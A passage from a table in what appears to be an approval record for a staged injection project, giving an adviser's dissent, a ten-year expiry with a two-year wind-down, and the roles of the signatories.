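| **Dissent** | One adviser opposed approval because the stage is too small to test the regional forecasts but could create pressure to expand. |
| **Expiry** | Approval ends after ten years. The operator then reduces injection to zero over two years unless a new record replaces this one. |
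| **Signatures** | Builder, independent reviewer, scientific adviser, minister and public representatives, each for the part they judged. |
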